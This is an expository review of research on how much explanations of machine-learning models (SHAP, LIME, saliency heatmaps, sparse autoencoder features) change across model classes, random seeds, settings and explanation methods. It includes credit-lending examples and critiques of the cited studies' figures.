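*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (March 2026) uses rank correlation to compare SHAP attributions case by case across five kinds of model: logistic regression, random forests and three versions of boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost). It reports 93,510 comparisons on 24 datasets with between 4 and 856 features. They cover only the test cases for which all five models predicted the same class, 68% of them on average.

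In 35.4% of the comparisons the rank correlation was below 0.5, and in 18% it was below 0.3. The mean correlation was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and logistic regression. Among the tree models, the mean was 0.71 to 0.73 between two versions of boosted trees and about 0.6 between a random forest and a boosted model. The top three features, which people read first, were not the same in 77% of comparisons, and in 8% there was no overlap among them.

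In a dataset of people's incomes, XGBoost and logistic regression made the same prediction for 200 people, but the explanations differed. Those for XGBoost consistently ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest, while those for logistic regression put education, sex and age first. An auditor looking for discrimination would probably investigate sex if given the logistic regression explanations, but might not if given the XGBoost ones.

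Two details weaken the comparison somewhat. Logistic regression averaged 79.2% accuracy on test cases and the tree models 81.8% to 82.7%, so a lender with a tolerance of one percentage point would not consider logistic regression as accurate as the tree models. In a repeat of the experiment with LIME on five datasets, the gap between the two kinds of pair shrank from 0.26 to 0.08, so some of the original gap may come from SHAP.

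#### Why trees and linear models disagree

The proposed cause is interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value (its weight times its distance from the average) does not depend on any other feature. A tree can split first on one feature and then on another, so the SHAP value of each can depend on both.

Suppose a borrower's true risk is credit use multiplied by recent inquiries, plus missed payments. Credit use and inquiries both average 1, missed payments are rescaled to average 0, and all three vary independently. A tree model can approximate this rule closely. The best linear model replaces the product with credit use plus inquiries minus 1. The lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 4. One applicant has 2 for credit use, 2 for inquiries and 1.2 for missed payments.

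| | Risk | Credit use | Inquiries | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree model | 5.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Linear model | 4.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Both models refuse her, but the main reasons are credit use and inquiries under the tree model and missed payments under the linear one. More data would not remove this difference, because no linear model can represent the product. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* proves that if the true relationship contains an interaction, explanations from two tree models agree more than explanations from a tree model and a linear model, and the gap stays above some positive constant however much data there is.

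The proof relies on tree models becoming alike as the data grow. The basis for this is that they come to predict the same classes, but SHAP usually explains a score or a probability, and two models can agree on every class while their probabilities differ. In the experiments the tree models differed considerably, with a mean correlation of 0.68, which is 0.32 short of perfect agreement. Changing to a linear model lowers the correlation by another 0.26, and interactions may explain this drop but not the 0.32 gap among the tree models.

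#### A reliability score for each case

For a lender that wants to know whether one applicant's explanation would survive a change of model, the same study proposes a reliability score. It is the average rank correlation between the attributions of all pairs among $k$ models that make the same prediction:

$$R(x) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho\big(\phi_{M_i}(x),\,\phi_{M_j}(x)\big)$$

If three models have pairwise correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the score $R(x)$ is 0.7. The suggested rule is to report an explanation when the score is above 0.7, call it tentative between 0.5 and 0.7, and treat no single explanation as definitive below 0.5. In a test that calculated the score from four models, a fifth model's explanation agreed with the others in 89.2% of cases with a score above 0.7 and 34.1% of cases with a score below 0.5.

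The thresholds come from the same datasets as the test, and the study describes the score as a heuristic without statistical guarantees. The score also depends on which models the lender compares. With four tree models and logistic regression, six of the ten pairs are tree–tree and four are tree–linear, and the average over all cases is 0.57. If the lender leaves out logistic regression, the average rises to 0.68, although the deployed model has not changed. A lender that reports $R(x)$ should therefore name the models it compared.

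### Whether the random seed matters

The study presents a controlled experiment on 20 datasets as proof that the disagreement comes entirely from the kind of model, not from training randomness. Every model learned from the same training cases. XGBoost and logistic regression had a mean rank correlation of 0.37, while two XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of 1.000, with no variation.

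But all the models used default settings, and by default XGBoost builds every tree from all the training cases and features, so the seed has nothing to randomise. Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, states more generally that boosted trees are deterministic unless the analyst turns on subsampling of rows and columns. The perfect score therefore almost certainly comes from comparing a model with an exact copy of itself.

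Boosted trees can disagree once subsampling is on. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, trained 100 such models to predict a car's actions from its position relative to other road users. All 100 performed within 2% of one another. Their agreement on the ranking of 42 features, measured by Kendall's $W$, was 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. For $m$ models, this converts to an average rank correlation of

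$$\bar\rho = \frac{mW-1}{m-1} = \frac{100 \times 0.32 - 1}{99} \approx 0.31$$

which is lower than the average between tree models and logistic regression in the March 2026 study. For 32 graph neural networks on the same task, $W$ was 0.07, or an average correlation of about 0.04.

Spieker and colleagues were somewhat reassured by the models' agreement on the few most important features, which was 0.6 to 0.9 by a measure called kappa. The version of kappa they cite assumes that chance agreement is 50%. With 42 features, two unrelated rankings would agree more often than that, because most features are not at the top of either. They would score about 0.91 for the top feature and 0.58 for the top five, so the reported figures are not good evidence of agreement.

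Boosted trees retrained with different random seeds sometimes disagree less than this. When Bensmail trained them on gene data with subsampling on, most of the models converged on one explanation.

For neural networks, the March 2026 study itself contains evidence that randomness matters. Its comparison of three model classes gave these results:

| Pair | Mean rank correlation | Share of comparisons below 0.5 |
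|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 46.9% |
| Neural and tree | 0.51 | 48.8% |

Two neural networks disagreed with each other almost as often as a linear model and a tree did. The study attributes this to random starting weights and data order, and notes that its theorem does not cover this case. So changing the seed would change some of a lender's explanations if it uses neural networks, but none if it uses boosted trees with default settings.

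#### Credit and insurance models

Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, measured how often the reasons given to an applicant would change. They used two credit datasets and one on car insurance claims, with 1,000 people from each. On each dataset they trained 100 models with the best settings they had found, varying only the seed. They also assembled a wider set of the best 36 of 1,224 models, which differed in type, settings and training sample as well as seed. They used the same reference records to compute Shapley values for all the models, so random sampling in the explanation method could not cause differences between explanations.

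The table gives the percent chance that switching between two models in a set would change the explanation. Reordering the top three features does not count as a change, but a change of sign does.

| Change | Models compared | Credit card | Give Me Some Credit | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different top three | Seed only | 51.1 | 35.6 | 43.4 |
| Different top three | Wider set | 79.4 | 59.9 | 76.6 |
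| A top-five feature reverses direction | Seed only | 9.3 | 10.4 | 0.6 |
| A top-five feature reverses direction | Wider set | 54.9 | 29.0 | 23.6 |

A new seed alone changed the top three reasons for a third to a half of applicants, but it seldom turned a reason against the application into a reason for it. Reversals were much more common in the wider set. This suggests a lender should worry most about contradictory letters when it changes its type of model or its settings. The comparisons include some applicants who would have received different decisions from the two models. If the lender accepted half of all applicants, these would make up 4% to 13% of the total, too few to account for most of the changes.

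#### Starting weights, data order and dropout

Apicella and colleagues examined each source of randomness separately in their pools of 100 networks. On three tabular datasets, networks that differed only in their starting weights generally had the lowest top-k overlap. Networks that differed only in data order or in which units dropout switched off usually shared more top features. When everything varied at once, the overlap was about as low as with starting weights alone. On two image datasets, the differences between the sources were much smaller.

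The researchers do not claim to know why the results differ, because the tabular and image experiments also used different architectures. They suggest that convolutional networks may learn similar low-level features each time, or that chance overlap is more likely among an image's thousands of pixels. The second suggestion does not explain a difference in average overlap, because two random selections of 10% of the features overlap by 10% on average, whether there are 20 features or 3,000.

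They also varied how close to the best accuracy a network had to be, from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. On the image data, the overlap hardly changed as this margin widened and many more networks qualified. Keeping only the most accurate networks may therefore not make explanations more consistent, since the explanations from those networks agreed with one another no better than those from the rest.

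### Fine-tuned language models

Developers usually start from one pretrained language model and adjust it slightly for a task, which might make language models less exposed to this problem. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, tested this with CamemBERT, a French model with 110 million parameters. They fine-tuned 200 copies to separate news from opinion articles. All the copies began with the same pretrained weights, and the seed affected only the initial weights of a small added classification layer, the order of the articles and the dropout.

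The explanations came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the words. For two short news texts, the copies' explanations had average correlations of 0.15 and 0.39. Restricting the comparison to copies whose accuracies did not differ significantly gave similar figures. Three copies classified one article correctly, but two emphasised its punctuation and conjunctions while the third emphasised the political parties and institutions named in it.

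A logistic regression model using 19 features of the writing, such as the proportion of adjectives, gave identical explanations every time, but it was less accurate. It classified 88.9% of articles correctly, compared with 93.1% to 96.6% for the CamemBERT copies.

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, studied when fine-tuned copies of a model agree in their explanations. They trained 200 copies of CamemBERT for French and 200 of RoBERTa, a similar model, for English. In their simplest task, one class of ten-word sentences contained the name "John" and the other contained "James". The copies' explanations agreed almost perfectly because that one word decided the class. Shuffling the other words reduced agreement only slightly.

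They then replaced "James" with a random word, so the second class was recognisable only by the absence of "John". Agreement for that class fell to about 0.7, although models could still learn the task perfectly. An attribution can only score words that are present, and no word in these sentences identified the class.

The difference between real tasks was larger. Explanations were more stable when models distinguished astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts, which is easy to do from vocabulary, than when they distinguished news from opinion. The researchers suggest that vocabulary caused the difference, but the texts also differed in length and language.

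The two language-model studies report correlations on different scales. Loncour and colleagues correlate each copy's explanation with the average of all the others, which removes much of the noise. With many copies, this figure is roughly the square root of the average correlation between two copies. Their 0.7 therefore corresponds to about 0.49 between two copies, and the 0.15 and 0.39 that Bogaert and colleagues found would be about 0.39 and 0.62 on Loncour and colleagues' scale.

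### When the analyst's settings choose the explanation

Explanations can also change without any randomness in training. Bensmail fitted 10,000 logistic regression models that use the activity of 1,000 genes to distinguish tumours from normal tissue. Bensmail randomly split the patients into training and test sets 100 times and, for each split, fitted models with 100 different strengths of penalty on the squared weights. For a given training set and penalty, such a model has exactly one solution.

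The most and least strongly penalised models differed by only 0.21 percentage points in average accuracy, but shared only about 34 of their top 50 genes. The gene HMGCS2 was in the strongly penalised models' top 50 for 73 of the 100 divisions, but never in the weakly penalised models' top 50.

Biologists often try a range of penalties, average the resulting explanations and publish the top genes. Bensmail simulated this procedure on the same patients with two ranges of penalty, one strong and one weak. Average accuracy differed by 0.06 points between the two ranges. Each simulated researcher then picked ten genes for further study, leaving out 25 that appeared regardless of the penalty. On average, only 2.4 of the ten genes were the same under both ranges. HMGCS2 appeared in none of the 50 simulated reports that used a conventional range.

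Some methods stabilise explanations by averaging over many models, but the result still depends on which good models the analyst included. Two laboratories could each publish a stable list of genes and still disagree because one had tried stronger penalties than the other. For 43 of 50 simulated researchers, the averaged list also combined genes from the strongly and weakly penalised models more fully than any single model that researcher had fitted.

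### What predicts disagreement

For linear models, Brunet and colleagues derive how much a feature's attribution can vary among models whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. They use ridge regression, which adds a penalty of strength $\alpha$ on the squared weights. In such a model, a feature's attribution changes sign exactly when its weight does. For two features with an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of $r$, their condition means that each weight can differ from its best value by up to

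$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon\,(1+\alpha)}{(1+\alpha)^2 - r^2}}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, a weight can move from its best value by up to 0.10 if the features are uncorrelated, 0.22 if their correlation is 0.9, and 0.50 if it is 0.99. If the best weight is 0.3 and the correlation is 0.99, equally good models can have weights anywhere from −0.2 to 0.8. One lender could tell the applicant that this measure of her debt counted against her, and another that it helped. The sum of the two weights can move by only 0.10, so her debt as a whole has a similar effect in all these models.

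The formula also shows that strengthening the penalty by raising $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 1 reduces the possible change at a correlation of 0.99 from 0.50 to 0.08. The gene models behaved as this predicts. Among the most strongly penalised models, 45 genes reached the top 50 in at least 70% of the patient divisions, compared with 30 among the weakly penalised ones. A lender can get steadier explanations from a stronger penalty, provided that the model's accuracy does not suffer.

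Small datasets make all of this worse, because they make it harder to tell a slightly worse model from the best one. If the smallest detectable difference in loss is inversely proportional to the number of cases, four times as much data would halve the range of each weight. Poiret and colleagues, cited by Apicella and colleagues, found that explanations became more stable as the training data grew. Bensmail reconstructed a published search for disease markers and refitted it on 20 resamples of its patients. None of the 50 genes in the averaged list was in the top 50 of all 20 refits.

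Disagreement also tends to rise with the number of features, though not reliably. In the March 2026 study, the correlation between the number of features and agreement was −0.25. For datasets with more than 50 features, tree models and logistic regression had a mean rank correlation of 0.29. Agreement was below 0.5 in 61% of comparisons for a text dataset with 856 features and in 12% for a banknote dataset with four. The study treats this contrast as evidence about interactions, but datasets with many features usually also have more collinear features, and the experiment did not separate the two causes.

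Changing the model class alters explanations most when one class can represent a pattern that the other cannot. For neural networks, changing the random starting weights can alter explanations nearly as much as changing the class, while for logistic regression and default XGBoost the seed has almost no effect. If a lender moves from logistic regression to a neural network, the reasons it gives applicants may therefore change at the switch and again whenever it retrains the network.

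Uncertainty about a prediction is a poor guide to whether its explanation will be consistent. Brunet and colleagues compared how much the models' predictions varied for each person with how well their top five reasons agreed. The rank correlation was between −0.17 and 0.23 on the credit card and insurance data. On the third dataset it was between −0.34 and −0.58, so people with less certain predictions tended to get less consistent reasons. On the other two, a lender that sent only borderline cases for review would have missed many applicants who were certain to be refused but whose reasons varied between models.

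## How much of the disagreement comes from the explanation method

Brunet and colleagues explained all their credit models against the same reference records, so the changes they found came from the models. A lender that draws new random samples for SHAP after each retraining adds a second source of variation. The lender needs to know which source is larger to decide whether to make training more stable, which reduces only the differences between models, or to draw larger samples, which reduces only the noise from the explanation method.

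Write $\phi_i$ for a feature's attribution, $m$ for the training seed and $e$ for the seed of the explanation method. If the two seeds are independent, the variance of the attribution has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi_i) = \mathrm{Var}_m\big(\mathbb{E}_e[\phi_i]\big) + \mathbb{E}_m\big[\mathrm{Var}_e(\phi_i)\big]$$

The disagreement combines the variation between models that remains once the explanation method's noise has averaged out with the average noise for a single model. Their variances add, so if their standard deviations are 0.04 and 0.03, the total standard deviation is 0.05. Taking 16 times as many samples reduces the noise to about 0.0075, but the total only to 0.041. If the lender instead keeps the same model and the original number of samples, the total is 0.03.

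### Changing one seed at a time

Hwang and colleagues measured the disagreement due to the models and the disagreement due to the explanation method separately. They used decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network. To measure the models' contribution, they trained each model with five seeds and explained all five versions with the same explanation seed. To measure the method's contribution, they kept one trained model and ran SHAP with five explanation seeds. Each explanation seed selected a different random background, a set of 100 training records that SHAP uses to fill in the "unknown" features. Five runs give ten pairs of explanations per person.

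| Dataset | Records | Features | People explained | Larger source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 79 | Usually the model |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 198 | Usually the model |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 9,000 | The explanation method |
| US census income (Virginia) | 45,960 | 8 | 9,192 | The explanation method |

The pattern probably arises because small datasets leave more room for models to differ. However, four datasets are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences. Only 6.7% of the people in Give Me Some Credit had serious payment problems, and many features had small attributions, so a little noise could reorder those features.

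The size of the disagreement depended heavily on whether the researchers measured it with straight-line distance, top-3 Jaccard similarity or rank-biased overlap. On Give Me Some Credit, the distances between runs almost never exceeded the level for randomised explanations. Yet for one of the neural networks, the top three features changed in 49% of pairs and the main reason changed in 43%. The main reason changed in only 4% of pairs on German Credit and 6% on Diabetes.

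Alice, the German Credit applicant with two conflicting explanations, is an extreme case. The network gave her a 94% chance of being a bad risk, but no feature reached her top three in more than three of the five runs. Her existing credit lines ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. The median applicant in the dataset had three features that reached the top three in at least four runs.

A larger background dataset reduces disagreement when the explanation method is the main source of it. On Give Me Some Credit, using 1,600 background records instead of 100 reduced the share of pairs whose top three features changed from 49% to 19%. But SHAP has to run the model on more combinations for every added record, and one configuration with 100 records already took about 24 hours on a graphics card.

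The explanation seed controls only part of SHAP's randomness. When there are too many subsets of features to try, the version tested samples from them, and the seed has no effect on that sampling. With eight or ten features there are at most 1,024 subsets, so SHAP could try them all. German Credit has 16 features and 65,536 subsets, so some of the disagreement there that appears to come from the models may be sampling noise.

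In a further test of this noise, Hwang and colleagues used every training record as the background, so no records were chosen at random. On German Credit, the top three features still changed in about 9–13% of pairs for the neural networks, while on Diabetes the changes fell to almost zero. The Diabetes results are therefore clearer evidence that models cause most of the disagreement on small datasets.

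### Steady explanations from a K-Means background

Summarising the training records gives steady values with less computation. K-Means divides the records into groups and replaces each group with one representative record near its average. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs, but the explanations were often far from those SHAP gave with the full training data.

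For example, suppose a model adds 1 to the risk of anyone who has missed at least two payments, and the background contains four borrowers with 0, 0, 0 and 4 missed payments. The model adds 0.25 on average for these borrowers. K-Means might replace them with one borrower who has missed one payment, for whom the model adds nothing. An applicant with four missed payments then gets an attribution of 1 for missed payments instead of 0.75. If her credit use has an attribution of 0.8 in both cases, the main reason given for her risk changes from credit use to missed payments, and rerunning SHAP will not reveal the problem.

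For decision trees on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons with a K-Means background and 6% with a random one. They differed in 16% with Compress Then Explain, which selects real records that together resemble the whole dataset. The figures for neural networks are less certain, because some of the full-data explanations came from networks whose outputs did not quite match.

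With a K-Means background, the values compare an applicant with a set of representative borrowers instead of the actual ones, so Hwang and colleagues do not call the results errors. A lender that wants the comparison with actual borrowers can use the full data to explain the results for a few hundred applicants, then check whether the K-Means background gives the same main reasons.

### Five networks and five explanations in education

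In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, Swamy (2025) made a similar comparison using neural networks that predict from students' clicks whether they will pass an online course. For each course, she trained five networks with different seeds and explained their predictions for 100 students. She then explained the best network's predictions five times, each time with a different seed for the explanation method.

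The main explanation method was the Contrastive Explanation Method, which looks for the smallest change in a student's behaviour that would reverse the prediction. On the four open online courses, the attributions varied a lot between networks but little between repeated explanations of one network. In two courses, the repeated explanations hardly varied. In another course, the time a student spent on videos in week 10 had an attribution of 0 for one network and 0.34 for another, although the networks were about equally accurate.

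Two of these courses had more than 5,600 students each, so disagreement between models also occurs in datasets larger than Diabetes. The amount of noise also depends on the explanation method. When Swamy repeated the test with LIME and SHAP, both the training seed and the explanation seed caused considerable variation. She measured this variation by the standard deviation of the scores, which, like straight-line distance, can miss changes in the ranking.

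Swamy also tried to stabilise the networks with adversarial training. Explanations from the Contrastive Explanation Method became more consistent in several courses, and the networks stayed as accurate as before. LIME and SHAP explanations did not clearly improve, and they became less consistent on a course with only 214 students. This is consistent with much of their variation coming from the methods' own sampling, which changes to the network cannot remove.

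### When the method decides which network looks stable

An explanation method can affect how models compare even if it has no random component. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, a position paper for ICML, Elangovan and Ting (2026) call general claims about stability "scientifically invalid without cross-method validation". They compare such claims to reporting statistical significance without naming the test.

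Their evidence comes from three convolutional networks that sort chest X-rays into five classes, such as tuberculosis and COVID-19. All three had already been trained to recognise everyday images. For the first ten passes through the X-rays, training changed only the layers added for the new task, and for the next ten it also adjusted earlier layers. Elangovan and Ting compared each network's heatmaps after pass 8 with those after pass 19. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times, so that corrected mistakes would not count as instability.

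The heatmaps came from two relatives of Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++. LayerCAM uses a separate gradient at each position, much like the element-wise version of Grad-CAM that Pillai and Pirsiavash used. Grad-CAM++ gives each channel a single weight, calculated from higher-order gradients. The main measure was the overlap (Jaccard similarity) of the highlighted regions, where heat was above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table also gives the correlation between the two heatmaps.

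| Network | Accuracy (%) | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 97.3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 93.6 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 97.3 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM when stability is measured by overlap, but DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. For COVID-19 images alone, InceptionV3's overlap fell from 0.720 with LayerCAM to 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 has the lowest overlap under both methods, so part of the ranking stays the same. However, it also has the highest correlation under both, so a claim about stability needs to specify the measure as well as the explanation method.

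#### Objections and limits

Elangovan and Ting respond to the objection that one well-chosen method is enough by arguing that there are no agreed criteria for matching methods to networks. They also argue that changing heatmaps matter even when accuracy stays high, because regulators and doctors expect trustworthy explanations as well as correct predictions. They partly accept the view that methods measure different things and that disagreement between them is therefore normal and informative, but argue that, if so, results from one method cannot support a general claim about stability.

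That last reply also shows how modest the position is, since a researcher who writes that a network's heatmaps are stable "under LayerCAM" already satisfies it. Elangovan and Ting go further and want journals and conferences to require at least two methods, and regulators to make manufacturers specify the method in their applications. Requiring lenders to specify their method would also make sense, because a lender that switches explanation methods can change an applicant's letter without changing its model. Another response would be to train a network until two methods agree, as Schwarzschild and colleagues did.

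The experiment supports the general warning better than it supports the advice to prefer DenseNet201. It covers one task and two closely related methods, and it compares two stages of the same training run, not retrained networks. All three networks also improved between those stages, from an AUC of about 0.97 after pass 8 to above 0.99 after pass 19. (AUC is the chance that a network scores a random image of a condition above a random image without it.) Some changes in the heatmaps may therefore reflect improvements in how the networks classify images, even images they had already classified correctly.

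The final networks also differed in accuracy, despite their similar AUCs. DenseNet201 misclassified 6.4% of the 3,354 test images, while the other two each misclassified 2.7%, a difference of about 124 images. A hospital would want a strong reason to accept those extra errors for steadier heatmaps.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Some explanation methods must themselves be trained. One example is the sparse autoencoder, which researchers often use to study the inner workings of language models. It splits a network's internal activations into learned features. These features are patterns such as "adverbs of frequency" or "percentage signs", unlike the input features of a credit model.

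A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a list of activations $x$ from a much longer list of features $f$, of which only a few are active at a time. In the common TopK design,

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the rebuilt activations $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature adds to $\hat{x}$. Because training starts from random weights, two autoencoders can find different features in the same language model. This variation comes from the explanation method, since the language model has not changed.

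#### Matching the features from two runs

The order of the features is arbitrary, so researchers first have to pair features from different runs. They usually compare directions by cosine similarity, where 1 again means identical. Suppose feature A1 from the first run has similarities of 0.95 and 0.80 to features B1 and B2 from the second, and feature A2 has similarities of 0.90 and 0.10. Matching each feature to its nearest neighbour pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, which here is A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.70.

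Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, applied this algorithm separately to the encoder and decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities were at least 0.7. They trained two autoencoders on the same activations of Pythia 160M, a small language model, in the same order but with different seeds. The two shared 42% of their features. For the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they compared nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight.

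Many of the unshared features were still easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. A researcher who trained only one autoencoder could easily miss such a feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

#### Consistency as a goal

Song, Muhamed and colleagues are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025). They argue that researchers should measure consistency routinely and choose designs that improve it. Without consistency, other groups cannot reproduce a finding, and people must relabel the features after every training run. Consistency also matters when a company publishes features learned from private data, because outsiders cannot check them against that data.

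Their measure is the average similarity of the matched pairs:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\text{pairings}}\sum_{(i,j)}|\cos(a_i, b_j)|$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are decoder directions from the two runs and $n$ is the number of features. TopK autoencoders reached about 0.80 on activations from language models. This does not mean that 80% of the features matched. If half of the pairs had a similarity of 1 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass the threshold of 0.7.

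Song and colleagues also use a theorem about when a dictionary of features is unique apart from order and scale. The autoencoder must rebuild the activations exactly from $k$ features at a time, and no two such combinations can give the same result. The theorem also requires a particular set of $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ examples for $d$ features, which is 940,800 in their artificial test, where $k = 3$ and $d = 16$. They used only 50,000, and the TopK autoencoder still recovered the true features with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard design. TopK can therefore work well with far less data than the theorem requires, for reasons the theorem does not explain.

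On real language models, Paulo and Belrose found the opposite ranking, with standard autoencoders more consistent than TopK ones. The artificial test may have favoured TopK because its autoencoder had the correct number of features and the correct $k$, which nobody knows for a language model.

#### What the unstable features are

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, an early language model, and counted how often each feature reappeared across runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing the unstable features had little effect on the rebuilt activations or on GPT-2's predictions, even when four times as many unstable features were removed as stable ones. Longer training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about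 8%.

As a group, the unstable features covered nearly the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise, but each run divided that region differently. For example, four perpendicular directions in a four-dimensional space can each combine all four of the usual axes equally, some with a minus sign. Each direction then has a similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 to every axis, so no feature would match at 0.7, although the directions and the axes describe exactly the same space.

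As with the networks in earlier sections, consistency can involve a trade-off. A standard autoencoder with similar sparsity had almost no unstable features but accounted for 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this trade-off by collecting features from several runs, keeping those most likely to reappear, and briefly training a new autoencoder that started from them.

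They also trained autoencoders on an untrained version of GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score well, but a much smaller share of the features was stable when the autoencoder was retrained. Retraining therefore revealed a problem that they would have missed by relying on plausible descriptions.

#### Newer results

Autoencoders can perform alike and still have different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on different numbers of activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million. With 5 million activations, a TopK autoencoder rebuilt the activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features met Paulo and Belrose's criterion for a match. With 50 million, 29% did. Weaker matches can be misleading. In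 one pair, one feature responded to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

Training many autoencoders takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict from a single run which features would reappear in others. Their classifier used six statistics, such as how often a feature is active and how close its direction is to those of its ten nearest neighbours. It ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% using frequency alone. Closeness to neighbours was the best single predictor. Crowded features were more stable, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

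The choice of $k$ mattered greatly. In the same experiments on Pythia 70M, 64% of the features were stable with $k = 64$, but only 3% with $k = 256$. Nearly four fifths of the features with $k = 256$ were rarely or never active, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

The headline figures for different language models are not directly comparable, because the researchers defined a shared or stable feature differently.

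| Language model | Features per autoencoder | Where a feature has to reappear | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | One other run | 30% |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | One other run | 42% |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | At least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
| Pythia 70M, $k = 64$ | 8,192 | Both of two other runs | 64% |

#### Comparing two language models

All these figures come from retraining the autoencoder on an unchanged language model, so they do not show whether two language models have the same features. That is harder to test because activations in two models may have different lengths, and the same direction can mean different things in each. Researchers can instead check whether two features are active on the same words. Lim and colleagues did this for matched features from two runs on one model and found a median correlation of 0.90.

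Their classifier, trained on Pythia 70M, also predicted stability well in larger Pythia models. Stable features therefore have similar statistics in those models, but the features themselves may differ. Ghosh and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Lan and colleagues, who found that the spaces covered by the features are similar even across language models. But similar spaces do not guarantee matching features, as the four-dimensional example shows.

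The two-seed design would work here too. Researchers could retrain a language model with several seeds, train several autoencoders on each version, and match features across all the autoencoders by the words that activate them. Suppose two autoencoders trained on the same version share 42% of their features. If autoencoders trained on different versions also share 42%, there is no evidence that the versions differ. If they share only 20%, retraining the language model has probably changed some of its features.

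## Whether an explanation can be both faithful and the same for every retrained model

An explanation method that ignores the model gives the same explanation for every retrained model. If a lender's model used 20 features and the lender gave each one a score of 1/20 for every applicant, its explanation letters would never change, but applicants would learn nothing from them about the decision. Agreement between explanations is therefore useful only if the explanations also depend on the model.

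### Heatmaps that survive a scrambled network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of whether a heatmap depends on what a network has learned. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original. Randomising the weights destroys what the network learned, so a heatmap that shows what the network relies on should change. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

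Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Backprop passes the gradient back through the network but discards negative values at each ReLU, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM heatmap. Both methods produce heatmaps that resemble the output of an edge detector. Either method would probably produce nearly identical heatmaps for two retrained networks, but it would also do so for a trained network and a random one.

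Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, although Grad-CAM scored close to the two failing methods on one of the four similarity measures. Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. When they included the signs, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. A comparison of retrained networks that ignores signs can therefore find agreement that comes from the image.

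Later researchers questioned how much the weight test proves. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, cite earlier findings that the same method can pass or fail depending on the task and the network. They also point out that a heatmap of random noise passes easily because it doesn't resemble any other heatmap. Plain gradients are noisy, which may partly explain why they pass.

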